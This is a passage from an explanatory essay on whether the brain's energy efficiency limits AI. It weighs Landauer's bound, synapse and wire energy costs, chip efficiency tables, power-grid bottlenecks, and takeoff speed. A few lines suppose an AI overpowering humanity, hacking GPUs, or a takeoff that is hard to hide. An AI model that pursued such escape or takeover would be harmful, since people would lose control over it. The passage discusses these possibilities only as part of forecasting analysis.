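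The two also disagree about how hard it is to move past human level. Byrnes points to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. He says that getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman took very little more. Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman in Go took 30 to 300 times more computation, and he expects AI in general to improve more slowly than this as it passes the best humans. At the rate he gives for AI in general, an equally large improvement would take about 40,000 times more computation, or 4.6 OOMs.

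Byrnes returned to the dispute in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). He thinks that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a given approach allows, and that large gains come from changing the approach. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, better core learning algorithms have made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018. This estimate excludes gains from better data and from tuning software to particular chips. He does not consider the history of language models strong evidence about a future kind of AI. If he is right, one discovery could improve efficiency by several orders of magnitude within months. If the same gain instead requires thousands of small improvements, it could take human researchers many years, and a fast takeoff would depend on AI doing most of that work.

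## The view that brain efficiency is the wrong yardstick

Several of Cannell's critics think AI could far exceed people even if he is right about every physical limit. A brain has to run on 20 watts and fit inside a skull, and nobody can copy what it has learned into another brain. A data center can draw a billion watts, fill several buildings and run many copies of one trained system.

In 2023, Byrnes gave an extreme version of this argument, in which an AI can build computers only out of living brain tissue, so its hardware is no more efficient than ours. The AI could still fill warehouses with millions of brains in vats and use robots to feed them. Each brain could be much larger than one a person has to carry around, with chilled liquid to cool it and a radio link to a distant robot body. The AI's total ability could therefore be enormous even though its hardware has no headroom. Cannell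 objected that such brains would take too long to train, but this concerns speed rather than the AI's eventual ability.

### What the energy would cost

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, responded to *Brain Efficiency* by imagining an AI that is smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann in every way and thinks a thousand times faster, but uses ten thousand times as much energy per computation. He saw no reason for its developers to care about the extra energy, since energy is cheap and they are rich. Cannell calculated that, on the less favorable reading, this AI would draw 100 megawatts and need perhaps $10 million of electricity to train. He thought the energy use made little difference unless the hardware became proportionally more expensive too.

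Byrnes compared the cost of an AI system's electricity with a human wage. If the brain uses 20 watts, a system that draws 1,000 times as much power uses 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $2 an hour, well below the $14.25 minimum wage in Massachusetts, where he lived. A skilled worker who earns $100,000 for 2,000 hours of work costs $50 an hour, or 25 times as much as the electricity. At 10,000 times the brain's power, the electricity would cost $20 an hour, which is more than the minimum wage but less than the skilled worker's pay.

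The chips cost far more than the electricity. In the same discussion, Cannell estimated that renting data-center hardware that draws 1 kilowatt costs roughly $20,000 a year, including power. The table applies that price to larger systems.

| Power relative to the brain | Power | Electricity per hour | Chips and electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 1 kW | $0.10 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 times | 20 kW | $2 | $46 |
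| 10,000 times | 200 kW | $20 | $460 |

Electricity makes up about 4% of the total, which fits Kokotajlo's guess of less than 10%. But with chip rent included, the system in the middle row costs about as much as the skilled worker, and the one in the last row costs nine times as much. Cannell similarly argued that an AI 10,000 times less efficient than people could not compete with them. His argument holds for an AI that works at human speed. If the system in the last row thought a thousand times faster than a person, it would do an hour's worth of human thinking for 46 cents.

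Cannell expects energy to become a larger part of the cost of computing, because slower chip progress will keep GPUs useful for longer and let owners spread the purchase price over more years. Energy efficiency also matters more for machines that carry their own power supply. He puts the power budget for a self-driving car's computer at about 200 watts, and he expects robots to lag behind other AI until they have more brain-like chips. This lag could slow AI's growth if that growth depends on robots to build factories and power plants.

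### Larger minds and more copies

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where Cannell published his essays, replied to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that a superintelligence would make "a brain the size of a factory". He thought an AI could probably overpower humanity with the output of a single power plant, even under Cannell's assumptions about efficiency. Kokotajlo doubted that energy was a useful measure of ability. He pointed out that the staff of SpaceX use no more calories than the same number of high-school students but can do far more.

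Another commenter on Cannell's essay showed that training a single factory-sized mind would take a very large amount of compute. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling laws imply that a larger network needs proportionally more training data. Training compute is proportional to network size times the amount of data, so it grows with the square of the size. If a human-level AI takes 1e28 FLOP to train, one that is 10,000 times larger takes 1e36.

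At today's 1e13 FLOP per joule, that is 1e23 joules. *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts world electricity use in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours, or about 1e20 joules. Training the factory-sized mind would therefore take about 1,000 years of the world's electricity. The commenter expected smaller AIs to make human labor obsolete long before anyone could attempt that training.

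Running 10,000 copies of a trained model takes 10,000 times as much computation as running one, but no further training. Developers can run them on the chips they used for training. A training run of 1e29 FLOP over three months requires about 1.3e22 FLOP/s. The same chips could then run 13 million copies at 1e15 FLOP/s each, the rate that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain, or 13,000 copies if each needed a thousand times as much. Limited memory could reduce both numbers, but thousands or millions of new AI workers could still start within days of the end of training. This increase happens only once for each new model, and running more copies after that requires more chips or better software.

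### How many chips the world could power

Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by about 5 OOMs before it reached the limits of energy on Earth. The calculation has two steps:

- **AI's share of electricity.** Data centers used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity when Forethought made the estimate, and AI accounted for 10–20% of that. AI chips therefore used 0.1–0.3% of all electricity. Forethought thinks this share could rise 100-fold, to 10–30%.
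- **The total supply of energy.** Solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures.

Together these give a factor of 300,000. Capturing all of the Sun's energy output with equipment in space would add a further factor of a billion, or 9 OOMs. Forethought holds the energy use of each chip constant here, so more efficient chips would increase both figures.

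These are physical limits, not forecasts. The world economy uses about 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times that would be about a third of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Habryka's estimate was higher, at 10 to 30 OOMs, but the gap may come from a different starting point. The sunlight reaching Earth carries about 16 OOMs more power than one brain uses, but only 6.5 OOMs more than all the world's data centers used in 2025. Even with Forethought's lower figure, an efficient brain would not put a low ceiling on AI, because 300,000 times as many chips could run 300,000 times as many copies with no improvement in chips or software.

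### How long the chips and power would take

Cannell answered Habryka with his usual reason for expecting a slow takeoff, which is that hardware takes time to build. He calculated in 2023 that a typical 1-gigawatt power plant could run about a million GPUs. A data center of that size would cost more than $100 billion. Nvidia, the main supplier, then made fewer than 100,000 high-end GPUs a year, so a million would have taken more than ten years of its production. He also considered it unrealistic for an AI to get ten times as many GPUs by renting or hacking them.

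Habryka replied that the brain's energy efficiency was still irrelevant, because a shortage of GPUs is not a shortage of energy. Byrnes agreed that the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity to power them.

Events since then have weakened Cannell's argument about scale. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, covers plans for AI data centers much like the one he thought was out of reach. According to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the outlook, fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, an average of more than half a gigawatt each. The total is roughly the peak demand of the United Kingdom. Money is also less of an obstacle. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) notes that five technology companies now invest more, largely in data centers, than the world invests in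 oil and gas production.

His argument about time has held up better. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centers' electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the November outlook has a similar figure of about 1,000. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers is projected to triple over the same five years. Despite record investment, the agency now considers much faster near-term growth less likely than before, because too many parts of the supply chain are short at once.

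Some of the shortages are in chips, as Habryka and Byrnes expected. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* lists high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, alongside transformers and gas turbines. The IEA's chart of these bottlenecks has a scale of two to six years and also includes chip packaging, grid connections and new transmission lines.

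Electricity has become a bigger obstacle than Habryka and Byrnes expected, though because of delays in supplying it rather than its price. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* argues that electricity is now scarcer than chips, since power plants, transmission lines and substations take years to build and AI companies often want it much sooner. The problem is worst where many data centers share one local grid, as in Northern Virginia. In some of the main growth markets, planned projects would need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak.

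More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centers, are waiting for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency thinks better grid technology and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts connect fairly soon. Some American developers are avoiding the wait by building their own gas-fired plants. Such plants could supply data centers worldwide with 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, but turbine orders rose 70% in 2025 and manufacturers are struggling to keep up.

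Under these conditions, energy efficiency matters more than Kokotajlo suggests. A developer that must wait four years for a larger grid connection can't buy more power in the meantime, even if electricity is cheap. Chips that do twice as much computation per joule would let it run twice as much AI during the wait.

### Eventual ability and speed over months

The argument from scale defeats forecasts that treat the brain's efficiency as a cap on what AI can eventually do. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* drew a weaker conclusion from Cannell's figures, that rapid self-improvement would stall at the equivalent of about a billion human brains until the AI could greatly increase the world's energy supply. Kokotajlo replied that people would have lost control long before then, so a stall at that level would be no comfort. He did accept that energy companies would notice a project of that size,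 which would make a takeoff that depends on huge amounts of power hard to hide.

Forecasts that cover only months, however, must account for the time it takes to expand the supply of electricity and hardware. If electricity use by AI-focused data centers keeps tripling every five years, a tenfold increase will take about 10 years, and Forethought's 300,000-fold increase will take 57. Computing power will grow faster than electricity use as chips improve, and AI and robots might eventually speed up construction. A single company can also grow faster than the industry by buying or renting existing chips. But even if an AI reached human level tomorrow, new data centers would still need turbines, transformers and memory, some of which take years to arrive.

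Adding hardware can therefore take AI far beyond people over decades, but it can't provide several orders of magnitude within a year. A takeoff that fast would have to come mostly from using existing chips better, and the headroom in software limits how much faster AI could become that way.

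## How close the brain is to the physical limits on energy use

Cannell estimates the gap between the brain and its physical limit at about one order of magnitude, and Yudkowsky estimates it at a factor of half a million, but they use different limits. Yudkowsky uses Landauer's bound, the minimum heat any device must release to erase one bit of information. Cannell starts from the same bound but adds the energy he thinks is needed in practice to switch reliably, calculate precisely and send signals along wires. His critics reply that the laws of physics don't require most of that extra energy.

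### Landauer's bound

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy needed to erase information. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without checking which it holds. The reset turns two possible states of the cell into one. Under the laws of physics, two complete states of the world never merge into one, so the difference must remain somewhere outside the cell. It ends up in the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat.

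The amount of heat follows from entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. For W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin.

1. The reset halves the number of arrangements available to the cell, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2.
2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
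3. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q ÷ T when they absorb an amount of heat Q.
4. Q ÷ T must therefore be at least k ln 2, which means that Q is at least kT ln 2.

At body temperature (310 kelvin), this is about 3e-21 joules, or about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), the unit used in most of the later dispute.

For half a century this amount of heat was too small to measure. Antoine Bérut and colleagues measured it in 2012, in an experiment that Johnston (2012) described in *Wiping data will cost you energy*. They used a laser to create two neighboring wells, either of which could hold a tiny bead. The bead's position stood for a 0 or a 1, and they tracked it as it moved from one well to the other.

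The bound is lower when the computer erases less information. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) gives the general minimum as kT times the drop in entropy. A memory cell that holds a 0 nine times out of ten contains only about 0.47 bits of information, so resetting it can take about half as much energy as resetting a cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1.

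A calculation that loses no information has no such minimum. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* credits Charles Bennett with starting, in 1973, to study how algorithms could save energy by making more of their steps reversible. For example, a computer that multiplies two numbers loses no information if it keeps the answer and one of the original numbers (other than zero), because it can recover the other by division. The extra numbers it keeps fill up memory, but the computer can copy the final answer and then run the calculation backwards, which clears the memory without erasing information. Bennett and Landauer wrote in Scientific American (1985) that there seems to be no minimum energy for a step of logic.

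Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that this saves energy in a computer that people use more than once. The computer has to erase the old input and whatever else it stored before it can start on a new problem. Many computer scientists think this overhead is manageable. The disagreement continues, but it does not affect the bound on erasure itself.

### What the brain's energy could pay for

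At the minimum of 3e-21 joules per bit erased, the brain's 20 watts could power about 7e21 erasures a second. The brain has 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events a second, so this is enough for 7 million to 700 million erasures per event. If each event erased only one bit, the brain would be using at least 7 million times the minimum energy.

That ratio doesn't measure waste, because a synaptic event does more than erase a bit. Carlsmith's full report for Open Philanthropy cites an estimate by Hänninen and colleagues (2011) that the most efficient current digital multipliers erase about 8 × n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers. For 8-bit numbers, that is about 512 erasures. If a synaptic event is equivalent to one such multiplication, the lowest ratio falls from 7 million to about 14,000. Some of the energy goes to adjusting the connection and getting the signal to the synapse. A device can reach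 Landauer's bound only by working extremely slowly, so the brain also uses some of the energy to work faster.

About 40% of the brain's energy goes to tasks other than signaling, by rough estimates. Leaving out that share would lower the ratio of the brain's energy use to the physical minimum by less than half.

Carlsmith uses the 7e21 figure differently, as an upper limit on the computation needed to match the brain. An ordinary FLOP takes two numbers and outputs one, so a computer that doesn't save the inputs erases at least one number's worth of bits per FLOP. If the brain used 8-bit FLOPs, it could perform at most about 9e20 per second. If each operation required 512 erasures, the maximum would be about 1e19 per second.

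But the brain may not work by anything like FLOP, and some calculations take a great many FLOP even though they need not erase any information. For example, a computer needs a great many FLOP to factor a large product of two primes, but this need not lose any information, since multiplying the factors gives the original number back. A limit on erasures is therefore not automatically a limit on the FLOP needed to imitate the brain.

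Carlsmith puts more weight on arguments about the brain's hardware. Each molecule of ATP, the brain's main fuel, releases about 25 kT of energy, and the brain uses at most about 2e20 of these molecules a second. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain would need at least 10 of them to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would put the limit below 2e19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith concludes that matching the brain is very unlikely to take more than 7e21 FLOP/s. This limit is almost 7 OOMs above Carlsmith's best guess of 1e15, so it rules out only the most extreme estimates. Wolpert accepted the calculation as a rough first pass but said that a rigorous version would take a large research project. For instance, the brain constantly takes in new information, while Landauer's bound applies to the drop in entropy at each step of a calculation.

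### The energy of a reliable switch

Cannell's argument for a higher limit starts from thermal noise. A device that stores a bit needs an energy barrier between its 0 and 1 states, or the random motion of atoms will flip the bit. The chance of an error is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the barrier height. At room temperature, a 0.1 eV barrier fails about 2% of the time, and a 1 eV barrier fails less than once in 1e16 tries. A modern GPU performs about 5e18 switches a second, so it needs error rates at least that low.

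When an ordinary chip discards a bit, it turns all of the bit's energy into heat. Cannell therefore takes 1 eV, about 50 times Landauer's bound, as the practical minimum energy for a reliable switch. For parts that can tolerate frequent errors, such as synapses, he uses 0.1 eV.

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, objected that a high barrier need not mean a high energy loss, because some of the energy used to represent a bit can be recovered when the bit is erased. The barrier also has to be high only while the computer needs the bit. After that, the device can lower the barrier, let the bit become random, and then slowly reset it.

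DaemonicSigil tested this idea with a simulation in *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*. A single particle represented the bit by its position, and erasure was allowed to fail at most about once in 1e15 attempts. Erasure took about 20 kT of energy when the device left the barrier up and forced the particle over it. Lowering the barrier first reduced the energy to 0.81 kT, 17% above Landauer's bound of 0.69 kT, but this method took about 1,200 times as long as the particle typically needs for a single jump. A computer could compensate by using many erasing units in parallel.

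Cannell replied that noise also affects the parts that raise and lower the barrier, and that holding them steady would use the energy the method was supposed to save. DaemonicSigil answered that the parts could move in exactly the same way each time, like electric charges fixed to a spinning wheel. They would then carry no information about the bit, so nothing extra would need to be erased.

Both of them had relied on the work of Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, who later joined the discussion. Cannell had quoted Frank as writing that any reliable irreversible device must lose about 1 eV per operation. Frank explained that he had been describing conventional designs, which throw away the energy of each signal. More complicated methods can in theory get closer to Landauer's bound, but they generally take longer, and most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls,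 which can be substantial. DaemonicSigil is therefore right that thermodynamics doesn't require 1 eV, but nobody in the exchange described a working device that does much better once the controls are included.

### The cost of precision

The number of ions (electrically charged atoms) that cross a synapse represents a graded quantity rather than just a zero or a one. A strong connection lets through more ions than a weak one. If N ions each cross at random, their number varies by roughly √N, so the receiving cell can distinguish only about √N levels. Eight-bit precision, which is 256 levels, therefore requires about 256², or 65,536, ions.

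*Brain Efficiency* rounds this to 100,000 and allows 0.1 eV for each, or about 1e-15 joules per multiplication. At 1e14 to 1e15 multiplications a second, the brain's synapses would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

The result depends heavily on the choice of 8 bits, because each additional bit requires four times as many ions. Measurements in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, suggest that synapses there average about 5 bits of precision. A 5-bit synapse needs only about 1,000 ions and one sixty-fourth as much energy as an 8-bit one. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits but argues that the most precise ones use most of the energy. He also notes that artificial networks need about 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn, and that the number of ions crossing a typical synapse is close to the predicted 100,000. The match in ion numbers suggests that synapses are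 about as efficient as analog devices of that precision can be, but it does not show that a machine has to use an analog device to do the same job.

DaemonicSigil made this objection too. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and discards them erases at most 16 bits, so its thermodynamic minimum is about 0.32 eV, about 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Cannell answered that this ignores how multipliers work. He estimates that even a minimal digital multiplier needs about 10,000 switches and 100,000 short segments of wire, so it would use about as much energy as the analog version.

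The table shows how much the minimum depends on these assumptions. The last row is Cannell's 10 watts for the brain divided by his estimate of 1e14 to 1e15 synaptic operations a second.

| Basis for one 8-bit multiplication | Energy |
|---|---|
| Erasing the two inputs at Landauer's bound | 0.3 eV |
| 512 erasures at Landauer's bound | 10 eV |
| 512 erasures at 1 eV each, without wires | 500 eV |
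| 65,536 ions at 0.1 eV each | 6,600 eV |
| What the brain uses per synaptic operation | 60,000 to 600,000 eV |

The brain uses 10 to 100 times Cannell's minimum for synapses, but 200,000 to 2 million times the lowest figure in the table. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million falls within the second range, although he reached it by a different argument. Cannell and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mostly about which row of the table is the right standard, and much less about how the brain works.

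### The cost of wires

Wiring takes up most of the volume of both brains and chips, and Cannell argues that it has its own minimum energy use. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometer long, that pass a bit from one to the next. If each transfer takes between 0.1 and 1 eV, sending a bit one millimeter takes 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 1e-15 joules). Wires in real chips use roughly that much energy, which Cannell took as strong support for the model.

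The model's minimum for the brain is close to the brain's actual energy use. Cannell estimates that the brain has a billion meters of wiring, which carries an average of 10 bits a second. At 1 eV per nanometer, sending these signals requires about 1 watt. If the brain can tolerate less reliable signals, 0.1 watts would be enough.

Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, because moving it does not erase it. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. The energy that set the drive moving can be recovered when it stops. Wires on a chip do lose energy, so the question is whether they have to lose as much as Cannell calculates.

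In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes (2023) rejects the idea that a metal wire works like a row of tiles. When a chip raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimeter long, the voltage rises along the whole wire at almost the same time. Different parts of the wire therefore never hold different bits, so no information is lost as the signal travels, and Landauer's bound doesn't apply to each nanometer.

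The loss comes instead from charging and discharging the wire, and it grows with the square of the voltage. Chips use about 500 millivolts because ordinary transistors need that much to switch reliably. On the wire itself, a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out clearly from the noise. Lowering the voltage that far would make the loss about 500,000 times smaller, or nearly 6 OOMs.

To get this saving, engineers would need either a tiny converter to raise the voltage at each transistor or a new kind of switch that works at around a millivolt. Byrnes thinks several such designs are physically sound, and researchers have demonstrated some of them in the laboratory. He doesn't expect them in commercial chips any time soon, because manufacturers would have to make billions of them cheaply and reliably on every chip.

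Byrnes also calculated the loss for ordinary wires at 500 millivolts and got a figure close to both Cannell's minimum and the performance of real chips. The match between Cannell's minimum and real chips, which had encouraged Cannell, is therefore poor evidence for his model, since a different model predicts the same performance. A commenter traced the tiles to work by the engineers Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov on the densest possible chip, in which each wire is hardly longer than a switch and the energy is used to copy each switch's output to about four others. For longer wires, Cavin and Zhirnov used the same formula as Byrnes.

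Another LessWrong user, spxtr, tested the minimum against a real product, a coaxial cable 100 meters long. More than 90% of a 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz turns into heat along the way. The rest is still far stronger than the thermal noise, and with an ideal receiver it could in theory carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is then about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, 200 times less than the lower end of Cannell's range. But one reader of *Brain Efficiency* had already pointed out that ordinary 10-gigabit Ethernet uses 2 to 5 watts at each end of a 100-meter cable. Counting the data sent in both directions, that is 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, also below the supposed minimum.

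Cannell answered that he regretted calling the figure "fundamental", and the essay now calls it a "baseline". He wrote that he had meant a tradeoff between energy and space. A coaxial cable saves energy partly because it is thick, and billions of such cables could not fit on a chip. He noted that the brain's thinnest nerve fibers use about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, while thicker, insulated ones use about 5, which is close to the figure for copper wires on chips. Cannell doubts that evolution and engineers arrived at such similar values by coincidence.

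Such a tradeoff probably exists, but it supports a much weaker claim from Cannell than a physical minimum would. His tile model also describes nerve fibers better than metal wires. A nerve fiber uses energy along its whole length because of the ion pumping that Yudkowsky criticized, and a metal wire doesn't have to do this in the same way.

### The prize contest

The argument over wires grew out of a contest. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, was puzzled that so few people had checked them. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), he offered money for serious reviews of the technical claims. He meant to reward arguments that advanced the debate rather than to decide who was right.

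In the contest's more than 100 comments, one participant asked how the brain could be anywhere near a thermodynamic limit when each signal at a synapse involves about 10,000 messenger molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cell must later pump back. Cannell replied, as he had to Yudkowsky, that a synapse does more than switch, since it also multiplies, updates its stored value and amplifies the result. The participant objected that this complexity still doesn't explain why thousands of molecules are necessary. Cannell's calculation for analog precision answers the objection if the synapse has to be analog, but it doesn't explain why a different kind of machine would need so many molecules.

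*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) announced awards of $150 each to Ege Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes. Cannell paid part of the prize money. Erdil had suggested comparing the minimum energy for wires with a real cable, though he doubted that a cable would beat it, and spxtr then did the calculation.

Gietelink Oldenziel had been very sympathetic to Cannell's view but became much more skeptical after the contest. He thought the tile model was probably invalid and said its claims needed peer review, though he still considered many of Cannell's points about design tradeoffs sensible and important. He said he judged the contest as a layman, so his change of mind is weaker evidence than the cable calculation.

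### What the brain spends its energy on

Measurements of nerve cells put the brain's energy use far above Landauer's bound. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated the energy that cells in a blowfly's eye use to transmit information. Carlsmith's report gives their result as 1e5 to 1e8 kT per bit, which is 5 to 8 OOMs above the bound. A typical spike in the human cortex uses 1e10 to 1e11 kT. An average neuron's spike reaches 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so each synaptic event uses 1e6 to 1e8 kT. These figures show how much energy the signals use, but not how much useful computation the cells do with it.

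The brain uses much of its energy to move information. William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated in 2021 that the human cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts, 35 times as much, for communication. This supports Cannell's emphasis on wiring. It also means that a machine whose wires used much less energy could save most of this power even if its computing elements were no more efficient than synapses.

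Some biological processes are far more efficient than nerve signals. Wolpert helped show that ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells, use only about 100 times the energy that Landauer's bound requires for their computation. He expects neurons to do much worse, since they use complicated machinery to send a single bit down a fiber. The ribosome result means that evolution can get within about 2 OOMs of the bound at body temperature. But making proteins is a very different job from thinking, so we can't infer from ribosomes how efficient a brain could be.

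Neuroscientists may also have overlooked processes in the brain that lose very little energy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank suggested slow chemical changes near equilibrium as a candidate. There is no direct evidence for or against these changes playing a role in thought, and Frank's working assumption was that any effect would be small. The brain's main signaling processes clearly lose a lot of energy, because they depend on diffusion and on pushing ions across membranes.

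### What thermodynamics settles

Landauer's bound is well established, and the brain operates several orders of magnitude above it. Cannell disputes neither point, but DaemonicSigil complained that his wording suggested otherwise, because a claim about thermodynamics sounds almost as certain as a mathematical proof. Analog signals and ordinary wires are engineering choices, and someone could invent better ones. Cannell agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation", which excludes reversible computers.

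The bound rules out some apparent ways to save energy, such as cooling the computer. Cooling it to 3 kelvin reduces the minimum energy per erasure to a hundredth of its room-temperature value, but a refrigerator must then move the heat back into the warm surroundings, and the energy it uses cancels out the saving. The minimum total energy needed to erase a given number of bits therefore depends on the temperature of the surroundings, whatever the computer's design.

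Thermodynamics allows machines that use far less energy than the brain for the same work. At 512 bit erasures per multiplication, the minimum power for 1e15 multiplications a second is about 0.0015 watts, less than a ten-thousandth of the brain's 20 watts. This minimum covers only the multiplications and assumes no loss in the wires, so a complete machine would need more.

### What remains open for engineers

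Nobody knows how much of that gap a practical machine could close. Wolpert and colleagues argued in 2024 that older studies of the physics of computation left out constraints that every real computer faces: it has to finish quickly, and each of its parts can connect to only some of the others. Digital chips also have to keep time with a clock. Wolpert's group argued that newer methods, developed for small systems far from equilibrium, could help show how much extra energy these constraints require. They did not calculate a new minimum for the brain.

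The brain's size is another uncertainty. Cannell estimates that it is 10 to 100 times wider than a computer of equivalent power would have to be. Because wires lose energy in proportion to their length, a brain a tenth as wide would need only a tenth as much energy for its wiring, but it would have a hundredth of the surface area to lose heat through. Cannell calculates that if it used the same total power as the actual brain, it would reach about 1,180 kelvin without active cooling.

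Several readers objected that a machine can pump its heat to a large radiator elsewhere, much as the human body uses blood and sweat, so it doesn't have to lose heat through its own surface. One of them calculated that water flowing at 100 meters a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square meters could carry away 400 megawatts. That is an extreme example, but a compact computer that used as much power as the brain would need to lose only 10 or 20 watts. Cooling alone therefore seems unlikely to prevent engineers from building something smaller with shorter wires, although they would still have to make the components small enough.

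DaemonicSigil also saw no reason to dismiss superconducting wires, which carry current without resistance, since some already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Cannell considers them impractical for the foreseeable future, and therefore of no use to an AI that tries to improve itself within days. One critic replied that an AI able to design much better hardware could still cause a takeoff, even if its software had little room for improvement. How quickly that could happen depends on which chip improvements are feasible and how long the new chips take to manufacture.

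## How much more efficient chips can become

The best AI chips of 2026 perform about 1e13 operations per joule. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the current type of transistor could allow a few hundred times more, while Landauer's bound would allow up to a few million times more. Getting from the first limit to the second would require a different way of building computers, which so far exists only in small prototypes.

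### What chips achieve per joule

Chip makers quote speeds for several number formats. A 16-bit format can represent about 65,000 values, an 8-bit format 256, and a 4-bit format 16. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so a fair comparison has to use the same format for each chip.

The table divides each chip's peak speed by its maximum power. The figures for the first three chips come from the hardware news site Wccftech. Those for Google's and Amazon's chips come from heise online's *Microsoft Azure*, which estimates the chips' power. The last two rows use figures from the chips' makers, Microsoft (in *Maia 200*) and Nvidia.

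| Chip | Year | Power | 8-bit operations per joule | 4-bit operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 700 W | 2.9e12 | no 4-bit mode |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 1,200 W | 4.2e12 | 8.3e12 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 1,400 W | 3.6e12 | 1.1e13 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2025 | 1,000 W | 4.6e12 | no 4-bit mode |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | 2025 | 700 W | 3.6e12 | 3.6e12 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 2026 | 750 W | 6.8e12 | 1.4e13 |
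| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 2,500 W | 7.0e12 | 1.4e13 |

The power figure for Rubin is each chip's share of a whole data center's power, because Nvidia says only that 40,000 of the chips fit in a 100-megawatt site. The chip alone would be more efficient than the table shows. Maia 200 might be slightly less efficient than shown, since heise online puts its power at 880 watts.

Much of the recent gain in efficiency comes from lower precision. Blackwell Ultra does nearly four times as many operations per joule at 4 bits as the H100 does at 8 bits, but only 25% more when both chips run at 8 bits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports that Nvidia made the chip up to 50% faster than the B200 at 4-bit work by giving up speed on 8-bit integers and 64-bit numbers.

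Google's newest chips are harder to judge. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that they deliver up to twice the performance per watt of the TPU v7. However, heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* shows that the new training chip's headline speed is for 4-bit operations, and the TPU v7 has no 4-bit mode. If the performance-per-watt figure also compares 4-bit with 8-bit operations, the change of format could explain all of the improvement.

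The same pattern goes back further. Nvidia's Hot Chips talk *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) attributes a thousandfold rise in single-chip speed over ten years to several causes. Simpler number formats contributed a factor of about 16, and instructions that do many multiplications at once contributed 12.5. Newer manufacturing processes with smaller transistors contributed only 2.5. These factors describe speed, not energy, but they show that little of the progress came from the transistors themselves.

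Developers can make few further gains from simpler number formats. AI formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. Future chips will therefore have to improve mostly through better circuits, which is slower. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency at a fixed 16 bits doubles every two years. The organization's 2026 overview gives a doubling time of about 2.7 years.

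### The limit for present transistors

Almost all processors use a technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), in which transistors represent bits by switching wires between a high and a low voltage. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far engineers could improve it. Their model adds the energy that the transistors use to the energy that the wires use:

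energy per operation = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

They considered 4-bit operations and gave each quantity a range of values that a highly optimized future chip might reach:

- **Q**, the energy of one switch, is 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules. The low end is about ten times Landauer's bound, which leaves a margin for reliability.
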